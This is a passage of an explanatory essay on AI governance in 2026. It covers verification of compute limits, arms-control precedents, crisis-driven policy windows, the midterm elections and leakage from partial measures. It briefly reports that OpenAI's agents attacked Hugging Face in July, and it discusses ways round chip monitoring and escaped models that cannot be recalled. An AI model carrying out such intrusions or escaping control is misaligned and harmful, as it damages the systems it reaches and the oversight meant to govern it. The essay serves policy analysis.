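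Baker and colleagues doubt that the features in current chips would withstand a determined government. They cite Intel's report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable Intel and AMD technology in 2024. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw once a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million chips would cost about $120 billion. Ansari replies that the chips don't have to be tamper-proof. A state laboratory could open and alter one chip but could hardly alter thousands, and inspectors could look for signs of tampering. A back door added at the factory would be far more dangerous because every chip would have it.

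Separate devices avoid some of these weaknesses, since both sides can help design them and take samples apart. A network tap would record some of the data passing between chips, and sensors would record the chips' power use. The developer would declare what it had run, and the verifier would rerun randomly chosen parts of it on a small computer cluster that both sides guard. If the results matched but the site had used far more power than the declared work needs, the verifier would suspect a second, secret job.

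Engineers could add some of these devices to existing data centres, but the strongest taps would require new hardware. Power readings also leave a margin of error, and a 5 percent margin at a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000, more than enough for the run of 10²⁵ operations. Developing the on-chip tools would take 18 months to four years, by one estimate that Ansari cites, and getting them into enough chips would take another four years.

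### Relying on people

Whistleblowing, interviews and espionage need no new technology, and they can expose a hidden site even if it has few chips. They work best against large projects. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4. If each person on a secret project of that size had an independent 1 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94 percent. For a project of 20 people, it would be 18 percent. As AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, which makes these methods less reliable.

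Governments can improve their odds of detecting cheating by rewarding informants. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors can follow up on a tip if governments let them in. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. A similar right in an AI treaty might deter some cheating, but governments may hesitate to make such a public accusation on the word of one informant.

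### What arms control shows

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), in force from 1994 to 2009, shows how much rivals will let each other see. American and Russian inspectors visited missile, submarine and bomber bases. They could choose a missile and count its warheads after the hosts opened its front end. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design. American inspectors also permanently monitored the gates of a Russian missile factory in Votkinsk. Each side used its own satellites to check the other's declarations, and the treaty forbade interfering with those satellites.

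Much of this also applies to counting chips at declared sites and watching the factories that make them. However, missiles are large and relatively few, and their purpose doesn't change between inspections. A data centre could answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon, without any change that an inspector could see.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a closer precedent for the problem of small hidden sites, and it had no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only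 after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

Supporters of verification can fairly say that the convention failed because it had almost none. But the case also weakens the calculation about whistleblowers. Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet programme, yet none of them exposed its scale for about 15 years. Each person in a closed state may have far less than a 1 percent chance of speaking out, and their decisions are not independent, because they all fear the same police. Vaccine laboratories can also look much like weapons laboratories, just as lawful and forbidden AI training use the same chips. Inspectors would therefore have needed to see a great deal inside Soviet laboratories to be sure whether they were making weapons.

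### Intrusion and secrecy

The more an inspector sees, the more the inspector's government could steal or attack. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this often prevents agreements that both sides would otherwise want. An inspector with free access to a training run could copy the algorithms or the model. A full list of data centres would show a rival what to target, which matters if states are threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Baker and colleagues consider the danger of disclosing locations bearable, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

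The proposed solution for AI resembles the covers on the warheads because it would let the verifier check whether the developer had kept the rules without learning how the model works. The verifier would supply and guard the computers that run the tests, inside a building that the developer controls. The developer would search everyone who leaves and limit what information comes out, ideally to whether the model passed or failed.

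Each side would still have to trust the equipment. Beijing would worry that an American chip or sensor contained a hidden channel for spying, and Washington would doubt what a Chinese chip reported about itself. Joint design and random checks could reduce these fears, but the checks need more research. Some proposals would let an outside authority disable chips remotely. Ansari expects many governments to reject this if it lets the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, shut down other countries' data centres. Governments would more easily accept a system that only reports violations.

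Checking compliance with a research ban could require intrusive monitoring of people. Scher lists 28 methods, including software that monitors researchers' computers, undercover operations and lie detectors, although lie detectors have not been shown to be reliable. Governments that accepted all of these methods could still miss a small group working on a few chips.

### What today's tools could support

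If both governments admitted inspectors, they could verify some agreements now.

| Agreement | Could today's tools verify it? |
|---|---|
| Declare every data centre above 10 MW | Mostly, although a state might conceal one |
| Register all newly made AI chips | Yes, if the few countries that supply them cooperate |
| Switch off the chips at declared sites | Yes |
| Keep those chips running but limit what they train | Not against a determined government |
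| Ban training runs that need a few thousand chips or fewer | No |
| Ban certain research | Only partly, through informants and intelligence |

A complete shutdown is easier to verify than a partial limit, because inspectors only have to confirm that the chips have no power. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a shutdown as the reliable last resort at any monitored site. Governments would find a partial limit easier to accept, because they would much rather keep the chips running for hospitals, businesses and armies. MIRI's draft and Plan A both allow this, so both need the technical monitoring that is still years from being ready.

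Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for teams that try to defeat the verification tools. One of the two trials that would do the most to settle the dispute would have a government hide clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 chips while another team searched for them using satellites, power records, sales data and informants. Finding all of 29 independently hidden clusters would show with 95 percent confidence that the team could find at least 90 percent of such clusters. If the team kept missing the larger ones, even a treaty with loose limits would have to rely on trust.

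The other trial would take place in a working data centre fitted with taps and sensors. On some days the operator would secretly train a model while claiming only to serve customers, and the monitors would have to identify those days. False alarms would matter as much as misses, since either government could abandon a treaty over a false accusation. American and Chinese engineers would both have to take part, because China would have little reason to believe a success that only the United States and its allies had witnessed.

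## Whether political will can arrive in time

Inspectors and sensors are of little use until leaders are willing to let them in. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft treaty, concede that the political will for it does not exist. Supporters of such a treaty therefore have to hope that the will grows while governments can still stop or slow frontier AI. Some people think governments will act only after a crisis and want plans ready by then, while others fear that no plan will work that late.

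### Waiting for a policy window

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in 1984 how a measure that seemed hopeless can suddenly pass during what he called a policy window. The window opens when a problem has the public's attention, someone has a workable solution ready, and the people in power are receptive. It rarely stays open for long, because attention moves on or those people leave office. A group that starts drafting only once the window opens will often miss it.

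In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published by Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect a severe AI crisis to open a window for political action. Their hypothetical examples include AI failures that freeze financial markets and autonomous weapons that attack the wrong target. In an emergency, leaders decide faster and can get past people who would normally block them. Lasting rules will follow only if leaders present the event as a shared danger, someone whose authority others accept takes charge, institutions exist that can carry out decisions, and the main governments have compatible interests.

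The paper therefore recommends writing treaty texts in advance, in separable parts, with agreed red lines. It also recommends giving government AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies and developing ways to shut down a model quickly. Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to produce some kind of governance, but they do not assume that the outcome will be good. They warn that countries outside the negotiations will have to live with rules that others wrote.

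Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, is more pessimistic and thinks meaningful agreements in advance are nearly impossible. One reason is that governments keep changing their minds about what AI is. Talks that begin with deepfakes and jobs may turn to weapons, and each change reopens bargains that negotiators had already struck. The EU AI Act nearly failed this way when AI became politically prominent halfway through negotiations. Leicht also thinks a wake-up call becomes less likely as policymakers get used to AI progress.

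He expects heads of government to make a series of narrow deals in a hurry, and wants short proposals ready "in the drawer" for them to use. He cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning about meetings between leaders, because leaders who wanted to punish Germany sidelined the experts.

Leicht's opening example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships. It is an awkward precedent for crisis-driven governance because no new disaster prompted it. By his own account, Britain could no longer afford the naval race and the United States had little need for more ships. A race can evidently end because it costs too much. But an AI race may never become a burden in the same way, because AI companies can sell what they build, while battleships earned nothing.

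In *Architecture Without an Architect*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) argues that major change in global institutions requires crisis, and points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. He also describes the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to regulate early on, when nobody knows which rules it needs, but by the time the dangers are clearer, changing course is difficult.

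### How well the precedents fit

The historical cases differ greatly in how quickly binding rules followed and in what those rules required.

| Shock | Binding rules that followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl reactor explosion, April 1986 | Conventions on early warning and emergency help, September 1986 | 5 months |
| The same | Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1994 | 8 years |
| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act on US banks, July 2010 | 22 months |
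| First COVID-19 cases, December 2019 | Amended international health regulations, June 2024 | 4½ years |
| Report of the Antarctic ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 28 months |

Within months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments agreed conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping each other respond. They acted this quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines on both subjects, which negotiators could turn into treaties. This supports the advice to prepare texts in advance. But a duty to keep reactors safe came only eight years later, without penalties, and Russia was still running Chernobyl-type reactors decades afterwards. A comparable AI disaster might quickly produce a duty to report incidents but leave training unrestricted.

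The financial crisis led to deeper reform, but under unusually favorable conditions. Wilkinson and colleagues stress that it hurt every major economy at once, that experts understood the mechanism, and that central banks and finance ministries already had the powers to respond. An AI-enabled attack on one country might instead push its government to race harder against whichever rival it blamed. Domestic politics also helped. In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act passed the Senate with exactly 60 votes, and a Democratic president wanted to sign it.

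COVID-19 shows that a crisis can do great harm without leading governments to act together. It killed more than seven million people by the official count, and the World Health Organization already existed to coordinate a response, yet governments mostly acted on their own. The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected over 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and led Britain to centralise its response to cyber emergencies. It produced little international governance, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction. Anyone who considers only the crises that ended in treaties will overestimate how likely the next crisis is to produce international governance.

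The Montreal Protocol is the best-known case of action before disaster, and Chesterman cites it to show that governments can sometimes move quickly. Chemists had warned since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. The hole had alarmed the public but had not yet caused a catastrophe.

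That agreement was also comparatively cheap. A few companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits and expected to sell substitutes. American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would be worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone. In 1995 governments also banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them widely, but few generals considered such weapons essential. States and companies would have to give up much more to accept limits on frontier AI. As a contrast, Chesterman cites climate change, where action has been difficult even though the scientific consensus is fairly clear.

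Cost therefore seems to matter as much as whether a disaster has happened. Governments may take inexpensive precautions after a warning, even if they would accept a halt only after something much worse.

### The case that the option is disappearing

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments that decide to restrain AI in the future will still be able to. The restraint he has in mind is roughly the system in MIRI's draft treaty. He lists 15 ways governments could lose that option, sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

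| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | None | Governments lose track of existing chips, or chip production spreads | Someone finds a way round chip monitoring |
| Limits on training | Algorithms keep improving, or a new method needs far less compute | Developers can train across many small sites, or research limits fail | None |
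| Dangerous models | Someone trains one, releases it, or lets loose one that spreads on its own | None | None |
| Political feasibility | None | Society comes to depend on AI, or the balance of power between states shifts | Companies gain influence, states refuse inspection, or threats of enforcement lose credibility |

By these ratings, most of the irreversible damage is technical. A later government could overcome a company's lobbying but could not make researchers forget a better algorithm. The lowest estimate Barnett cites is that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Even at that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall to less than a seventh of its original level in 22 months, the time between the collapse of Lehman Brothers and the Dodd-Frank Act.

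He regards the training of a dangerous model as a turning point even if the developer never releases it. No government could prove to its rivals that it had deleted the model, because an inspector who watches someone erase a file cannot show that no other copy exists. Ordinary training places copies on many chips and saves more along the way. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a developer might extract them even from secure hardware.

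From then on, inspectors would have to watch for anyone running the model, even on small clusters, because running it takes only a few chips. If the model could do AI research, anyone with a copy could also use it to find better algorithms without another large training run.

Barnett's proposals stop well short of a halt:

- Find and register AI chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips.
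- Keep chipmaking equipment out of states that are unlikely to accept inspection.
- Pay for research on monitoring chips.
- Make developers report their models' capabilities, their incidents and their stocks of chips.
- Exchange information with rivals, such as the locations of large data centres.

He describes the sacrifice these steps require as relatively small. That is true compared with giving up more advanced AI, but chip companies would lose some sales, and a state that could not buy the equipment would not see the restriction as a minor precaution.

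Barnett works at MIRI, which wants a halt, and his paper does not explain how he scored the 15 pathways. The ratings are his own judgement and concern one system of restraint. He acknowledges that his measures matter less to governments that would settle for liability rules or company reports.

He also admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early, but this uncertainty also makes it hard to tell whether they still can. He counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to build a catastrophically harmful successor. METR has already attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, so a pessimist could argue that developers have built such a model or are about to.

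### Preparing for a crisis while keeping the option open

The two camps are less opposed than they seem, because preparation can do two different things. Suppose that a crisis large enough to move governments arrives at an average rate of *a* a year, that the option of restraint disappears at a rate of *c* a year, and that governments need *d* years to turn alarm into binding rules. The chance that they succeed is

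*a* / (*a* + *c*) × e^(−*cd*)

The fraction is the chance that the crisis comes while restraint is still possible. The other factor is the chance that restraint remains possible until the rules are in force. Treaty texts in a drawer shorten *d*, while registering chips and keeping dangerous models from being built lower *c*. With an invented rate of 0.15 for crises, or about one every seven years, the results are:

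| Rate at which the option disappears | Rules take two years | Rules take six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 a year | 49% | 57% |
| 0.05 a year | 68% | 73% |

With these numbers, slowing the loss of the option helps more than speeding up treaties, though doing both is best. The formula is too optimistic in one respect, because it treats the crisis and the loss of the option as unrelated. The crisis might itself be the escape of a model that nobody can recall. Faster AI progress could also bring both events forward, leaving less time to prepare.

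### The alarms of 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the year's best-known AI incident. Another incident involved access to Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme mainly for older people. These events were frightening but caused no known deaths, so they can show only how governments respond to a serious warning.

Concern about hacking had already prompted the Trump administration to begin voluntary reviews of new models. Chesterman notes that the tests used in these reviews are classified. The main responses after the July intrusion came within four months.

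| Time since mid-July | Response | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | The EU's AI Office formally requests information from developers | Binding, under a law adopted in 2024 |
| 10 weeks | Norway, Finland and other governments call for mandatory testing | None |
| 10 to 11 weeks | The United States and China announce a dialogue and an incident channel | None |
| 11 weeks | Six technology companies sign the White House accord | None |
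| 17 weeks | Nine governments and nine companies sign the Paris Declaration | None |

Governments had probably been discussing some of these steps before July, so the incidents were not the only cause. Still, the pattern fits Wilkinson and colleagues' claim that crises speed up existing institutions and rarely create new ones. The EU could make binding demands within weeks because it had spent years on the AI Act, whose enforcement powers happened to begin in August. Governments without such a law mostly issued declarations. The companies reacted faster than most governments, pausing some of their own training.

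### What voters were worried about

Americans were concerned about AI before the summer's incidents. Polls have measured that concern with very different questions, and people who give the same answer to one question may be divided on another. YouGov, the Pew Research Center and the Future of Life Institute asked about AI in general or about superintelligence, while NBC News asked voters about their choices in the November election.

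| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Pew, June 2025 | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Should superintelligence wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable? | 64% opposed developing it before then |
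| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | How much did AI and data centres matter to your vote for Congress? | 23% crucial, 33% a major factor |
| The same | Would you oppose a new data centre in your community? | 76% would |

The questions in the table are paraphrases. The NBC figures come from Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, which says the first of NBC's two questions was about data centres alone. Crowell & Moring say it also covered AI. Either way, a voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of superintelligence could have given the same answer.

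Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stand for voters' fears of losing their jobs to AI and paying more for energy. Neither fear is about losing control of AI or about biological weapons. The exit poll also found that two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, though accounts of that figure differ. That figure, too, combines many kinds of harm. Catastrophic risk came up in the campaign, and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned human extinction in his victory speech, but no exit poll result isolates the effect of catastrophic risk on votes.

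AI also competed with other issues. *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports that most voters in the AP Voter Poll, a survey of about 80,000 people, named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top problem. About four in ten wanted their vote for Congress to express opposition to Trump. A Democratic landslide under those conditions is not a mandate to restrain AI.

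Opposition to data centres was overwhelming. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count of 41 local measures in ten states, of which the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Other trackers give different totals. Some measures were bans, while others only advised officials. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans.

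### Political spending by the industry

AI companies and investors tried to shape the election through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns. The two dominant networks had opposite aims. Leading the Future, which the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman helped fund, wants light federal regulation. Public First, which Anthropic helped fund, wants stricter rules.

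| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, according to NDTV Profit | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Winners among the congressional candidates it backed | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The success rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge (2026) analysed the election spending records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs went to contested general election races.

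The largest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law and ran in a Democratic primary for the House. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost in June. The victory also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million because OpenAI employees objected so strongly. The investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, later said he would not give again.

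Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, also lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points, despite the money spent on her race. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a super PAC close to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on it. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, but he later endorsed state AI regulations that its funders oppose.

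Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear angry voters more than pro-AI spending. He may be right about what they say in public, but opponents of regulation don't need to win most races. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a few dozen friendly senators would be enough to stop one.

### How far the concern became binding

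Political will moved quickly in 2026, but how much of it became law depended on who had to agree. Concern about data centres produced binding limits on election day because local voters could decide directly. However, no town can inspect a model or limit its capabilities, and a company that cannot build in one place may build in another. A state can do more than a town, and Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has promised a moratorium on data centre construction. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the American capacity due by 2030, so her plan could slow the growth of compute, regardless of whether the models in those data centres were dangerous.

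Congress and the president would have to turn fear of catastrophe into law. By early December that fear had led to many bills but no federal law limiting what developers may build. Democrats had not settled who would lead on the issue. On 1 December their senators re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Lau and colleagues report that Schumer has not said whether he supports such a committee. The new AI safety caucus in the House plans to advise Congress quickly when a system malfunctions, so at least one group there would be prepared for the next incident.

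Congress moved fastest on chip exports, and the sequence closely followed Kingdon's account. On 29 October, when the New York Times broke the story of Jensen Huang and the former Megaspeed executive, lawmakers already had draft bills and the annual defence package was due. Within five weeks, leaders of both parties agreed to attach the chip restrictions to the package.

The scandal helped those bills because it concerned China, which both parties want to keep behind the United States. A loss-of-control incident might help a safety bill as much if one is ready, but a president who opposes restraint would still have to sign it.

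## Whether partial measures reduce the total risk

Nearly all the measures that governments and companies adopted in 2026 bind only some frontier AI developers. California's law applies to large developers, the Paris Declaration to its signatories, and American chip controls mainly to China. If governments never become willing to make a global agreement, measures like these will be all there is. They could lower the total risk, leave it unchanged or raise it.

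### The argument that partial measures fail

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, makes a systematic case for pessimism. The paper extends the prisoner's dilemma to many players and lists five conditions under which they cannot escape it:

1. Many actors decide independently.
2. Each chooses between restraint and advancing, and advancing harms the others.
3. Advancing pays better whatever the others do.
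4. Everyone would be better off if all held back.
5. Nobody can enforce an agreement to hold back.

If all five hold, everyone advances, and only removing one of the conditions will stop them. Dasdan believes that AI development meets all five and that the standard remedies leave them in place. Companies that restrain themselves lose ground to rivals, and governments cannot verify a treaty. Technical safety research would not end the race to be first. Better algorithms gradually make limits on compute ineffective. National rules send development to less cautious countries, "merely shifting rather than reducing existential risk".

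The proof shows that everyone will race, but not that every race is equally dangerous. Each player has only two options, so a developer that keeps racing counts the same in this game whether or not a law makes it test its models and guard their weights. To conclude that a national rule is useless, Dasdan must also assume that whatever the rule stops will reappear elsewhere, in full and at least as dangerous as before.

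Dasdan cites a 2016 model for this premise, *Racing to the precipice* by Armstrong and colleagues. Its teams skimp on safety to finish first, but the model has no countries for them to move between. Adding teams can also increase the danger in the model, which suggests that removing some could reduce it.

The fifth condition is also weaker inside a single country. In one of Dasdan's own examples, hockey players go without helmets for a slight advantage until the league makes everyone wear one. The US government could similarly impose a rule on all American developers, which would end the race among them, though not the race with China.

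Dasdan accepts that the conditions can hold more or less strongly, and that partial coordination may last where they are weak. Dasdan also says what would refute the paper's argument, including a verified voluntary pause of at least 12 months by the major developers, but the pauses of 2026 lasted weeks at most.

### A worked example of leakage

How much a partial rule reduces total risk depends on leakage, meaning how much AI development moves to places or actors the rule does not cover. Suppose AI development creates 100 units of risk, 60 from developers covered by a rule and 40 from everyone else. If the rule halves the risk from the work it covers and no work moves, the total falls to 70.

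If a fifth of the covered activity moves elsewhere and stays as risky as it was, the total risk is 76 units: 24 from the work that remains, 12 from the work that moved and 40 from the other developers.

| Share of covered activity that moves | Total if moved work is as risky as before | Total if it becomes twice as risky |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 70 |
| One fifth | 76 | 88 |
| One third | 80 | 100 |
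| One half | 85 | 115 |
| All | 100 | 160 |

If work is no riskier after it moves, even complete leakage only cancels the rule's benefit. Leakage makes the rule harmful only if the work goes to more dangerous developers, such as one with poor security in a country that requires no incident reports. The benefit vanishes once a third of the work has moved if moving makes it twice as risky, or once a fifth has moved if it becomes three times as risky. Moved work could also become safer if it goes to developers with fewer chips who build weaker models.

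The effect of a partial measure also depends on how much of the total risk comes from the developers it covers. If a country's developers accounted for 4 of the 100 units of risk, halving their risk would remove only 2. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, warns that strict rules in Britain alone might deny people the technology's benefits without reducing global risk much. It adds that doing nothing would leave the country with few tools to protect them.

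Resilience largely avoids the problem, because a hospital's backup power helps against an attack by any model, wherever it was built. In the example, defences that cut the harm from every source by 30 percent would reduce the total risk as much as the rule would if there were no leakage.

### What climate policy has measured

Climate researchers have studied leakage for decades. An emissions trading system makes companies in one region pay for permits to pollute, so they have a reason to move production elsewhere. The leakage rate is the rise in emissions outside the region as a percentage of the fall inside it. In the AI example, if a fifth of the activity moves and is as risky as before, covered risk falls by 36 units and outside risk rises by 12, so the leakage rate is 33 percent.

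*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 25 modelling studies that predicted leakage rates from about −8 to 90 percent, with an average of 27 percent. An earlier review by Branger and Quirion found an average of 14 percent. A rate of 27 percent would leave the total in the AI example at about 75, so the rule would keep most of its benefit.

Studies of what companies actually did found even less leakage in some respects. On average, they show no significant effect on international trade or on emissions at the same firms' plants outside the regulated area. This is only partly reassuring, because most of the trade studies cover years when the EU gave vulnerable industries many free permits, which left companies in those industries with little reason to leave.

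However, Chen and colleagues found a significant shift in investment towards unregulated places, and some of the studies found the shift was stronger in industries that can relocate easily or need less capital. Existing factories may stay where they are while companies build new ones elsewhere.

These results count against the premise of complete leakage. Dasdan's own table lists climate change as meeting all five conditions, yet partial climate measures have not pushed all the emissions elsewhere.

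Wider coverage also reduces leakage. In the modelling studies, covering another 10 percent of global emissions lowered the leakage rate by about 5 percentage points. One study estimated that leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28 percent to 3 percent if China joined the EU's efforts. Adding one large member to an AI coalition could likewise matter more than adding a dozen small ones.

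Unlike AI, carbon dioxide does the same damage per tonne wherever a factory releases it. The climate figures therefore help to estimate how much AI activity might move, but not whether the move would make it more dangerous.

### How easily frontier AI can move

Frontier training is probably fairly hard to relocate, because it depends on very large data centres and on researchers who may not want to move their families. A developer that left the United States would still face American chip controls.

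But AI companies are still deciding where to build much of their capacity, and they replace their chips every few years. The shift in investment that Chen and colleagues found could therefore happen faster in AI than in steel or cement. Companies can also use computing abroad without moving, as Chinese companies do when they rent chips in Malaysia. Similarly, when California put a price on emissions from electricity, utilities could buy power from neighbouring states, and the estimated leakage rate in one model was 45 percent.

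A developer that obeys a limit and does not relocate can still cause leakage. If it buys fewer chips, chips may become cheaper for others, just as a carbon price in one region can make fuel cheaper elsewhere.

Model weights move most easily, since someone can steal or publish them. A limit on training would probably weaken gradually, as companies build new data centres where the limit doesn't apply, while a limit on using a model could fail suddenly if someone released the weights.

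Leakage can also be negative, meaning that a rule reduces harm outside the area it covers. Companies regulated in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama cut emissions at their unregulated sites as well. Safety methods that a developer adopts to satisfy one government can spread in the same way, especially if the developer publishes them.

### How other developers respond

Developers that a measure does not cover may change their behaviour even if no activity moves. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal companies while AI advances from automating software work on machine learning to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each company divides its compute between customers, safety and research on more capable models. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three ruins them all. Each company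 therefore benefits privately from speed but counts only a third of the danger its speed creates.

| What the companies do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three race | 75% |
| One slows to the pace of a common rule | 57% |
| All three put 25 percent of their compute into safety instead of 5, with no limit on speed | 54% |
| All three follow a common rule on speed | 6% |

One company's restraint achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that the common rule would. Most of that comes from having one fewer company racing, which by itself would bring the chance of catastrophe down to about 61 percent. The other two companies also slow down, cutting the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50 percent to 35 percent. If the prize were smaller compared with what each company would keep anyway, though, a little restraint by one would make the others speed up.

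The extra safety work is partly self-defeating, because the companies respond to the lower danger by putting 75 percent of their compute into capability research. Gan expects the White House accord to have the same weakness, since it sets no limit on speed.

These figures illustrate a scenario. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of the competition so that the companies would race at an assumed speed. The model shows how partial restraint could help, but not how much it would help in practice.

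How much partial measures reduce the total risk depends on how dangerous each developer is, which explains why people disagree so strongly about their value. If three developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 27 percent, and it falls to 19 percent if one of them stops. If each has a 90 percent chance, the total falls only from 99.9 percent to 99 percent. Someone who thinks the danger is moderate therefore has good reason to value restraint by a few developers, while someone who shares MIRI's view of superintelligence will reasonably see it as a way to gain time at best.

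Partial rules can also do harm by covering the wrong companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it, for instance for medicine. If a regulator sets a low safety standard for the specialist alone, the developer can spend less on safety because it knows the law will make the specialist bring the product up to the minimum. The finished product can then be less safe than it would be with no rule.

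Setting suitable standards for both companies avoids this and can even leave both better off. That is a good argument against regulating only the uses of AI, which some critics of frontier laws prefer. The model does not cover accidents inside the developer's laboratory, but a rule that applied only to specialists would not prevent those either.

### Whether weak measures lead to stronger ones

A measure that removes little risk directly may still matter a great deal if it makes a stronger one more likely or takes its place. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains how companies can forestall a law by voluntarily doing just enough that campaigning for it is no longer worth the public's time and money.

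Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 4. If companies voluntarily provide 7, the law would add only 3, which is less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. The public ends up slightly better off, with 7 instead of the 6 it would have had after paying for a campaign. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* identifies conditions under which such voluntary action makes some people better off and nobody worse off. It also reports that companies released fewer toxic chemicals when membership in conservation groups, its measure of the threat of regulation, grew.

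This is less reassuring for AI if the missing 3 is the protection against catastrophe. Companies also lose a reason to keep their promises once a law becomes less likely.

The White House accord could be a substitute for legislation, since companies signed it while Congress was considering stricter bills. But *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) suggests that governments may turn to weak voluntary agreements because political opposition has already ruled out anything stronger. With Trump in office, that may be the better explanation. If so, the accord displaced very little, though it could still give a later Congress an excuse to wait.

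Some treaties that began with weak measures have grown stronger. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs, and within three years they had agreed to phase them out. Regular scientific reviews gave negotiators reasons to tighten the limits, and substitutes made doing so cheaper. Climate treaties have developed less steadily. The 1992 convention set no binding limits, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set them for rich countries, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 let each country choose its own target.

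The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that cooperation can go deeper if a few committed states start it and admit others later. If reluctant states join from the start, the others have to satisfy them before tightening any of the terms.

Partial measures can lead to stronger ones, as when California, New York and the EU made company safety frameworks compulsory. A reporting rule can also train the officials who would enforce later limits. But going from disclosure to restraint is a much larger step than going from disclosure to audits, and frontier AI has no cheap substitute like the ones that helped end the use of CFCs. A partial measure is more likely to replace a stronger one if it reassures the public without producing evidence, or if it prevents others from regulating, as a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws would.

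### The six routes compared

Governments and companies can pursue several routes at once, so the choice also depends on how each affects the others.

| Route | Who must agree | Risks it mainly covers | How it fails | Effect on the other routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
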